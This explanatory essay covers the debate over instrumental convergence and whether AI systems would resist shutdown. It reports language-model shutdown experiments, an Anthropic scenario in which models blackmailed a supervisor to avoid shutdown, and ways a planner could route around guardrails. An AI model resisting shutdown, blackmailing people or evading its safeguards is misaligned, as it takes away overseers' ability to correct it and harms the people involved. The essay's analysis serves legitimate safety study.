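A person or machine may want control for its own sake, which philosophers call a final goal, or because it helps with something else, which they call an instrumental goal. Zador and LeCun wrote mainly about control as a final goal, and the philosophers who worry about AI mostly agree with them about it. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not want control for its own sake. But Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the thesis isn't reassuring, because intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will care about human welfare or dislike power.

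The second kind is the subject of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Bostrom argues that achieving certain instrumental goals would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual example is staying switched on, since a machine that is off can't pursue its goal. Another is keeping the same final goal, since a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from giving it the goal of making few. Money, information and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal.

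The instrumental argument doesn't depend on testosterone, or on any feeling at all. A charity that wants to cure malaria raises money even if nobody who works there cares about being rich. So the examples of elephants and orangutans don't refute the argument, as several people told LeCun shortly after the article came out.

### The debate on Facebook

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and Zador joined the discussion. The thread is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected first, writing that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would stop it making money.

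Russell gave a simpler example using a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing that button, however small the chance that the human would interfere. Russell stressed that he had put in no hatred, emotions or survival instinct, and said nobody could dispute this "simple mathematical observation".

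Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can turn it off then.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.
3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way of adding terms later, when the machine behaved badly in a way they had not foreseen.
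4. Physics limits even the cleverest machine, and its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time with similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first answer works for a robot with one errand, but not for Olds's stock trader, which never finishes its work. The fifth is doubtful, because a specialised guard can beat a general machine only at the kind of attack the guard was built for, and the general machine can try another kind. The guard would also need a safe objective of its own. The second and third answers are the important ones, and most of the later discussion was about them.

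Zador doubted that killing the human was the best solution even for the robot. Violence would be risky because people might retaliate or build protector robots. An all-powerful robot wouldn't need violence, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that his conclusion followed from the MDP as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador was probably right about murder, but his force field example supports Russell's main point, because the robot would gain control without violence or any wish to dominate.

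LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He said this is true, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. The orangutan example is weak evidence, because an animal that forages alone has little to gain from controlling others.

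Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell said people do it all the time, such as when they build social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

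Both men were right about Facebook. The engineers made the mistake and then corrected it, but the ranking system could not resist the correction, and Russell was worried about machines that would. He gave the fossil-fuel company, which pursues profit as a fixed objective, as a harder case. He said such companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and outwitted everyone else. LeCun had cited companies as superhuman entities that societies keep in line with laws, though he admitted this occasionally fails.

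Bengio thought the disagreement might partly be about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean about eight million expected deaths. LeCun would not have accepted that description, because he thought existential threats had to be designed on purpose.

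By the end of the exchange, LeCun and Russell disagreed less than their tone suggested. LeCun said they probably agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of fixed incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objectives nobody could change. Bengio's last comment was that as agents become more powerful, mistakes in their objectives do more harm and leave less time to react.

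LeCun said in 2019 that hardly any AI systems were autonomous, because engineers trained them on an objective in advance and the finished systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that was driven by an objective and could invent new strategies for it in the real world. He has since proposed a design for one that would plan while it was running, so Russell's example applies more directly to the machines LeCun now wants to build than to the ones he was defending.

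### Working out the coffee example

An example with invented numbers shows how far each side is right. Suppose the robot values the coffee at 1, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it loses 0.01 in time and effort if it disables the switch.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.90.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

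The robot disables the switch because it gains 0.09 by doing so. More generally, it does this whenever

p × v > c + d

where p is the chance that somebody will switch it off, v is the value of the task, c is the cost of disabling the switch, and d is any penalty the designers have attached to disabling it. With these numbers, a penalty above 0.09 removes the incentive.

This supports much of LeCun's argument. The robot resisted because of a calculation, and adding one term changes the result. The formula also shows that Russell's "however small" holds only if the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. If the chance of a switch-off were 0.005, the robot would gain less than the 0.01 it would lose by pressing the button, so it would leave the switch alone.

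But the right penalty depends on the task. Suppose the designers choose a penalty of 0.2, well above what they need, and later send the robot to fetch a medicine that it values at 100. Disabling the switch now gains the robot 0.1 × 100 − 0.01 = 9.99, so the penalty is far too small to deter it.

The robot also has other ways to reach the same result. With the penalty of 0.2, fetching coffee after disabling the switch is worth only 0.79, so the robot won't do it. But if locking the kitchen door behind it takes away only 0.02, the robot can expect 0.98, which is better than the 0.90 it gets by behaving well. If the designers add a penalty for locking doors, the robot might wait until its owner is asleep, or persuade her that switching it off would be dangerous. Explaining Russell's position to Rossi, Richard Mallah said that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and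 that companies have strong reasons to sell a machine before they have finished. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

LeCun's best reply would be to penalise any loss of people's ability to switch the robot off, instead of listing the ways it could happen. The guardrail costs in his design would impose this penalty, but the machine would have to recognise such a loss even in forms its designers never imagined. Russell would prefer a machine that is unsure of its objective and therefore has a reason to let people correct it.

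### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to address the dispute mathematically. They cite Zador and LeCun among those who think the fear of power-seeking machines comes from treating machines like people, and they prove, without assuming that machines are like people, that a tendency to seek power can arise.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in an MDP with a finite number of states:

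POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here, s is the agent's present state, R is a reward function that gives every state a number, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit, and the formula averages over many possible reward functions.

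If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average reward for being off. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

The main results of Turner and colleagues concern what is best for "most" reward functions, meaning most of those produced by shuffling one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, an agent might either end up switched off or stay for ever in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Four different rewards can be arranged over these four endings in 24 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75 per cent, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown. With 99 places to stay instead of three, the figure would be 99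 per cent.

The proof is sound, but it assumes an agent that always behaves optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. A bigger limitation is that they count the ways rewards can be shuffled, but designers don't pick a reward function by shuffling. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can choose one of the six suitable arrangements, and Turner and colleagues admit that designers usually try to specify good rewards. So the theorems show that a machine doesn't need an evolved instinct to resist shutdown, but they don't give the probability that a carefully trained machine will resist it.

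Turner later described the Facebook debate as badly confused. He thought the participants should have specified a task environment and their beliefs about the machine's likely objective, then argued about how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal or that training would produce power-seeking. That would have helped, although LeCun and Russell would still have disagreed about the designers' skill, which no theorem can settle.

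A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley is closer to the coffee example. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, under Thornley's six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed. One assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result. LeCun's safeguard makes that assumption false by penalizing tampering, so that the agent does care. Thorstad's comparison is to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when his owner asks.

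### Doubts about how much the thesis predicts

Some philosophers think the case for instrumental convergence is weaker than it looks. Tarsney reports that Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts some convergent goals but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow warns that it is easy to make the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then everyone has a reason to want it, but that doesn't show whether a machine will try to take over, for example, a power station.

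Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the thesis by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. Suppose one path leads to a choice of tea or coffee, and another to a choice of tea, coffee or juice. An agent with random tastes likes juice best one time in three and then takes the second path. Otherwise both paths are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it takes the path with more options two times out of three. If a path improves the agent's chances no matter what it wants, as one leading to extra money might, the agent always takes it, even at a small risk.

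Survival fits this pattern because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. If the second path led to juice or water, neither path would include everything the other offered, and an observer who did not know the agent's tastes could not predict its choice. Tarsney thinks such cases are common, and that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because they would have to give up much less.

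If Tarsney is right, a weak machine's good behaviour is limited evidence of how a strong one will behave. A robot that can only disable a kitchen switch would gain little by seeking power and could lose a lot if it were caught. This fits Bengio's point about growing power better than LeCun's confidence that mistakes will show up early.

Thorstad finds two more gaps in the argument. The first is that an agent may have several goals at once. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and respect its owner's wishes does not necessarily gain by surviving, even though surviving helps it fetch the coffee. The second is that machines might resist shutdown in a wide range of situations but not in those where continuing would destroy humanity. The argument needs them to resist in those situations to show that people could not stop them, yet a disaster on that scale would prevent machines from achieving many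 of the goals they might have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly concludes that none of the leading defences of the thesis, including the theorems, establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

These objections lower the probability of a takeover but don't show that it is small. A machine with several goals is safe only if it gives the right ones enough weight, which is the problem Russell and LeCun were arguing about.

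### Language models that resist shutdown

Since 2025 researchers have tested some of this on language-model agents. The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Thorstad describes the fullest version, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems.

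The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

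A team at Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions explained the models' behavior. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team repeated the test with small changes, running each version 1,000 times, and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced during the test.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message appeared | 7% |
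| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have finished the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates the problem, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, and many of the failures were attempts to hand in the answers early or save work. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle also came up in a third of Gemini's failures in the first version and 89 per cent in the second. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 trials of each.

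The fourth row is the most informative because the threat of being wiped made no difference once the instructions were clear. It should have mattered if the models wanted to survive for its own sake. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models they would never run again, but Palisade's instructions left more room for doubt. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wording in their set-up, it worked less well than their own wording.

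One reader of the DeepMind report objected that the team's explanation of the behaviour didn't make it less of a concern. The reader argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, and that it complied later only because it gave explicit instructions more weight. A defender of the results replied that resisting shutdown because of a particular task is different from having learned self-preservation in general. The tests are good evidence that the model resists because of its task, but almost no evidence that it has learned to preserve itself in general.

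This is close to where the coffee argument ended. The models tried to stay on only until the task was done, as LeCun had said they would, and a clear safeguard stopped them even during the task. But the instruction to comply also looked like a clear safeguard, and Gemini still failed to follow it immediately in 16 per cent of trials. Even a perfect score in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

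Thorstad adds that shutting down a maths session harms nobody, so the tests don't show what a model would do if people had to stop it from causing a catastrophe. He also points out that the persistent resistance came largely from one of the 13 models. That is true when the models were instructed to comply, but without that instruction the three most capable models all resisted, which is less reassuring if later models are more capable still.

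### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* produced a more alarming result. In one scenario, the researchers gave Claude access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair. According to Thorstad, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that most of the models in the study resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some cases when the researchers had removed less harmful options. Telling the models not to do this made it less common but did not stop it.

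This is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because a model that has just read an instruction not to blackmail people is unlikely to think its users want it to. But the scenario is weak evidence of how often such behavior would occur in a real office. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the story put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal.

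They compare such research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many researchers were convinced that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

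Summerfield and colleagues see the same four faults in studies of scheming AI: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good reason. They suggest a simple control for shutdown tests, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown test has measured how models handle conflicting instructions, and the result seems sinister only because of the word "shutdown".

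They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. This is a fair warning against judging a model's character from a single example of its behavior. It is less comforting about safety, because an actor's threats on stage are harmless, while a company may connect a model to its real email, where a threat sent while playing a part still reaches somebody. Researchers therefore need to find out which situations lead a model to play which part, and the DeepMind tests are a good example of how to do it.

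In newer work reported by Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from their training data a human habit of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves the model's own survival. Under the first, models would have acquired an evolved drive through human writing, a possibility that Zador and LeCun did not consider.

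Training can also strengthen such tendencies by accident. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaire studies by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and more training on human feedback increased models' stated wish to avoid shutdown. Nobody had set out to teach the models these answers, although questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do.

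The most systematic assessment so far comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control, and assessed whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible" and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it) "weakly implausible". They found the evidence on whether models can copy themselves too contradictory to judge. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

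Uuk and Koivula's verdict is less dramatic than one might have expected, given that they work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. But the review covers only systems up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents with real systems in 2026. No study in it did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous behaviour, because a fully realistic test of whether a machine would seize control has to give it a real opportunity to do so.

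## Can safety be built into the machine's objectives?

If nobody can safely test whether a machine would seize control, a design that ruled out plans to do so from the start would be very valuable. LeCun thinks he has the outline of one. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the design of a complete machine, and the guardrails are a small part of it. He called it a position paper and expected that overcoming all the obstacles would probably take many years.

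### The parts of the machine

Suppose a household robot has to clear a dinner table while a child plays nearby. In LeCun's design, the robot would have six modules.

- Perception turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the state of the world, such as where the plates and the child are. It can leave out details that don't matter for the task, such as the pattern on the tablecloth.
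- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from each action. It might predict that a stack of plates will topple if the robot pulls out the bottom one.
- The cost module gives every present or predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy. A high number means something like discomfort, and the robot tries to keep the number low over time.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.
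- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. Before the robot clears a table, it might set perception to look for crockery and give more weight to the cost of breaking plates.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, and no later training changes it, because LeCun wants to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* says the intrinsic cost measures damage to the machine and breaches of hard-coded rules of behaviour, among other things. In the 2022 paper, LeCun also suggests costs for a low battery and for dangerous heat or chemicals. Other costs would make the machine curious, or make it find people's company pleasant and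 their pain unpleasant.

The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs from the records in memory. Suppose the robot leaves a glass at the edge of the table, and ten seconds later the glass breaks, which has an intrinsic cost of 8. If the critic predicted 2, its squared error is (8 − 2)² = 36, and training reduces this error by raising the predicted cost for glasses near edges. The robot can then avoid leaving glasses there without simulating every possible fall.

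### How the machine plans

To choose an action, the machine goes through these steps.

1. Perception estimates the present state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the machine repeats the prediction and the sum until it has found a cheap plan.
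6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, looks again, and makes a new plan.

Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model and part of its costs. With the guardrails written separately from the task, the planning problem is to choose the actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1] that minimise

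Σ ( C(s[t]) + w₁G₁(s[t]) + … + wₖGₖ(s[t]) ), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The sum runs over the predicted states s[1] to s[T], and Pred is the world model. C is the task cost, for example the number of dirty plates still on the table. Each G is a guardrail cost, such as the force with which the robot touches a person, and each w is the weight of that guardrail.

The intrinsic cost in LeCun's paper has a weak point: it is a weighted sum, and the configurator sets the weights so that the machine can concentrate on different subgoals. If the configurator lowered the weight on the cost of touching people almost to zero, the guardrail would be unchanged but useless. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the machine's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control, and he would allow more flexibility in the critic. Engineers could also prevent the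 configurator from changing the guardrail weights. But LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals, so nobody can yet say what else it might do.

Designers also have to decide how the machine should treat uncertainty. Suppose the robot carries a knife round a blind corner, with a 1 per cent chance that the child is there and a harm of 100 if so. A robot that averaged over the possible outcomes would count this as a harm of 1, while one that planned for the worst case would count it as 100. LeCun suggests searching for the worst possibilities when the machine faces an opponent, as in a game. Designers could do the same for guardrails, but a robot that always planned for the worst might never pick up a knife.

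### By design or by fine-tuning

LeCun wants machines that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase from his Harvard slides. According to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025), he repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025 and added that language models are made safe by fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further, for example on experts' answers or on people's ratings of its own answers. A company can cover the common questions this way, but in their conversation LeCun and Manyika discuss a "long tail" of others that it never trained for, on which a system that had seemed very clever suddenly produces nonsense. LeCun was talking about mistakes in general, but safety training has the same weakness. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand dangerous requests may still agree to one worded in an unfamiliar way.

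A planner with guardrails checks each plan before it acts, including plans for situations that nobody anticipated. A robot carrying a knife may never have been trained for a birthday party with a blindfolded child. But if its world model predicts that the knife will touch the child, a guardrail that measures contact between knives and people will heavily penalize the plan. Another advantage is that an engineer has a definite place to look when something goes wrong, which is rarely true of a language model.

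The contrast with language models is less sharp than it was. LeCun acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose the best. A company could have that second network reject harmful answers, and it would then serve as a guardrail.

LeCun's design also lets the machine act without checking its guardrails. Planning is slow, and the machine can plan only one complex task at a time, so it trains a faster network to copy the actions that planning would have chosen. In this reactive mode, the machine goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the costs. A robot that had planned how to carry a knife a thousand times would eventually do it by habit. The habit only approximates planning and is learned from a limited number of situations, so it too can fail in rare situations its training didn't cover. Engineers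 could add a quick guardrail check before every habitual action, but LeCun's description of this mode doesn't include one.

### A harm the guardrail doesn't see

A hypothetical example shows what guardrails can and cannot do. A robot has three plans for clearing a table while a child is nearby. In plan A, it takes the plates one at a time and walks around the child. In plan B, it swings tall stacks of plates over the child's head. In plan C, it sweeps everything onto a low shelf, including a bottle of cleaning fluid that the child will find an hour later. The robot's guardrail measures only harm the robot does directly to people, so it detects none in plan C.

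| Plan | Task cost | Predicted harm | True harm | Planner's total at weight 1 | Planner's total at weight 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 402 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The planner picks C, and increasing the weight on predicted harm doesn't change that, because C's predicted harm is zero. Replacing the weighted penalty with an absolute ban on predicted harm doesn't help either. The ban would eliminate plan B, but the planner would still choose C over the other remaining plan.

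If the guardrail measured every harm accurately, the totals at weight 1 would be 5, 6 and 11, and the planner would choose A, as it would at any weight above 0.75. Even if the guardrail registered a harm of only 1 in plan C, a tenth of the true figure, a weight above 4 would give A the lowest total. Designers can therefore compensate for a guardrail that underestimates a harm by increasing the weight, but not for one that misses the harm completely.

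The zero in plan C could have two causes. The world model may fail to predict that the child will open the bottle, or it may predict this correctly while the guardrail doesn't count poisoning as harm. Training the model on more video of children might fix the first fault, but it wouldn't fix the second, which is a mistake in the guardrail the designers wrote.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on making roughly this kind of machine safe, wrote the most detailed critique of the design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI, and that such a machine might be made controllable and kind. But he argues that this depends on finding the right intrinsic cost, that nobody knows how to write one, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably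 produce a machine that tries to escape human control.

He starts with three of LeCun's own suggestions.

- Hunger would be a cost for a low battery. A machine that expects people might not recharge it has a reason to flatter them, or to get into a position where it can recharge without asking.
- Pain would be a cost for damage. A machine that thinks people might damage it, or fail to protect it, has a reason to gain power over them.
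- Curiosity would be a reward for new experiences. A machine that expects people to give it dull work has a reason to arrange its own affairs.

This is instrumental convergence applied to particular objectives. Robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks when their batteries run low, and people don't fear them because they cannot plan beyond reaching the dock. The same objective of keeping the battery charged becomes dangerous only in a machine that can predict what people will do next month and can influence them.

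One answer is to remove the three costs. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any ambitious goal, even designing a better solar cell, has the same effect as those costs.

Another answer is that people have all three drives and can still be excellent colleagues, so treating the machines well should be enough. Byrnes replies that most people also care about others for their own sake. Sociopaths get hungry and curious too, but treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind in return. They may cooperate only while it suits them. So the designers would have to build in kindness separately.

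### A cost for kindness

LeCun's paper gives this a few phrases about enjoying people's company and praise, feeling good when they are happy and disliking their pain. Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would turn these into a program. In his version, the robot first records video while it moves about more or less at random. People then rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
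- Are people nearby feeling joy?
- Is it in their company?
- Is somebody praising it?
- Is anybody in pain?

The engineers combine the ratings into one score that penalizes the robot for pain, and train a neural network to predict that score for any new frame. Then they freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin and morphine. The people, delirious with pleasure, keep thanking it. The machine might achieve a perfect result, with 10 out of 10 for company, interaction, joy and praise, and zero for pain. Byrnes accepts that it might not do this, because it might never come to want something it hadn't tried, just as he isn't trying to get heroin. But he argues that nothing in the machine's cost function counts against it, so the designers would have no good reason to expect better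 behavior.

Adding questions about freedom and consent would fix this example, and LeCun could fairly object that he never proposed the scheme Byrnes describes. But Byrnes asked for a better scheme, and the burden of proof is on whoever says the machine will be safe. Better questions would also leave a harder problem, because a network trained on a limited number of ratings will make mistakes, and the planner's search for highly rated plans will include plans the network has rated highly by mistake.

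### A planner that searches for mistakes

An image classifier that mistakes one cat in ten thousand for a dog is still a good classifier, because nobody is searching for the images it gets wrong. A planner, however, searches many possible plans for the one that scores best on its objective, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the objective is wrong.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but is rated extremely good because of such a mistake. A planner that tries 100 plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. If it tries 100,000, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. Real planners don't search at random, but a search that moves steadily towards better-rated plans would also move towards such mistakes, so in this respect a more capable planner needs a better guardrail.

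Byrnes finds the problem in both parts of the cost module. The fixed cost must score situations that its human raters never saw. He imagines a machine that watches films of happy people because they score well on the network that measures kindness. It then starts making its own films, and a certain strange texture turns out to score higher than any real person could. The machine would then have a reason to stop people from turning the film off.

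The critic has to predict the costs of situations the machine has never experienced. A machine that could invent new technology could also choose actions unlike any in its past. If the critic wrongly predicted a very low cost for one of these actions, the planner would favor it over better ones.

One possible remedy is to penalise plans that are too unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes thinks this may have some merit, but that the simplest versions would also stop the machine from learning and doing research, which is what people want it for. He also mentions that if researchers could read off which outcomes a trained critic had learned to rate as good, they could compare these directly with what they had intended, and the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect.

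The paper was a sketch, and LeCun could say that every module in it needs years of work. Byrnes replies that if somebody proposed to breed a new intelligent species and spent only a few vague sentences on whether it would care about people, nobody would accept that the details could wait. Byrnes would stop the rest of the programme until researchers had worked out how to make the machines care about people, because otherwise they might publish instructions for building powerful, callous machines before anyone knew how to build friendly ones.

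Byrnes is right about the order for machines that approach human level. For a robot arm that takes 16 seconds to plan each movement, stopping seems excessive, and researchers need some working planners to find out how guardrails fail. He also notes that people have brains and are sometimes nice, which suggests that a solution exists. He doesn't consider this proof, because kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other people.

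### Would a modified design work?

A reader replied that Byrnes had misread the design, because the intrinsic cost would be computed from the machine's own representation of the world, not from raw video. The reader was correct, since the input in LeCun's paper is the state of the world as estimated by perception or predicted by the world model.

Byrnes answered that this might reduce the problem of unfamiliar images but would not remove it, and would create two others. First, people would have to rate lists of numbers that describe how the machine thinks about a scene, and they might not know what the numbers mean. If a person in the scene was physically comfortable but very unhappy, for example, the right rating would depend on which of these the machine was attending to. Second, the numbers would change their meaning as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost has to stay the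 same. If number 812 meant "child nearby" and the world model moved that information to number 95, a guardrail that reads number 812 would stop working.

One reader proposed making the world model learn very slowly, perhaps hardly changing over five years, so that people could keep up. That might work, but the main appeal of LeCun's machine is that it is supposed to learn new things quickly.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) gives the fullest reply. H-JEPA is the multi-level version of LeCun's world model, in which higher levels make longer-term and less detailed predictions. The paper proposes adding an Altruism Controller, which would record how much of each plan comes from concern for people and how much from concern for things such as power and resources. Practical concerns should dominate when a robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, but when it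 plans a whole day, the happiness of the people around it should matter more than a full battery. If a plan for the day seemed unusually selfish, or the situation was completely new, the controller would make the machine think again at a higher level.

This is a sensible warning system for some failures, but it would probably not catch plan C, because that plan is not selfish and the machine doesn't know that anyone will be hurt. To catch it, the controller would have to notice that something about the situation was new. The reply admits that the controller could fail, and that a machine able to tamper with itself could change anything, including the supposedly unchangeable intrinsic cost. It defends the proposal by arguing that no other practical approach comes with a guarantee either.

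The reply also proposes adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards of ethics, science and reasoning. Its author concedes that people disagree about these standards and that the work might be a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A commenter, possibly Byrnes, set the disagreement aside by supposing that only one person matters, an opinionated woman named Alice, but still had no idea what code to write.

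The author answered with a longer article, which proposed training the machine on the output of a language model that plays an exemplary actor. That would at least provide a source for the examples of good behaviour, but it would make the safety of LeCun's machine depend on the good behaviour of a language model, which LeCun had hoped to avoid.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton himself has proposed a drive of this kind. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he said that clever AI agents would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He wants developers to build machines that care about people as a mother cares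 about her child.

He thinks attempts to keep people dominant will fail because much smarter machines would find ways around them. He says caring machines would mostly not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is an ingenious use of instrumental convergence, but if the designers got the caring slightly wrong, the machine would have the same reason to resist correction.

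LeCun responded on LinkedIn that same week, in a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025). He described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of what LeCun himself had been saying for years, that engineers should hardwire machines so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two main guardrails he named were submission to humans and empathy, but he also wanted many simple ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025) gives his examples, which include not running people over and not swinging an arm about when people are near, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

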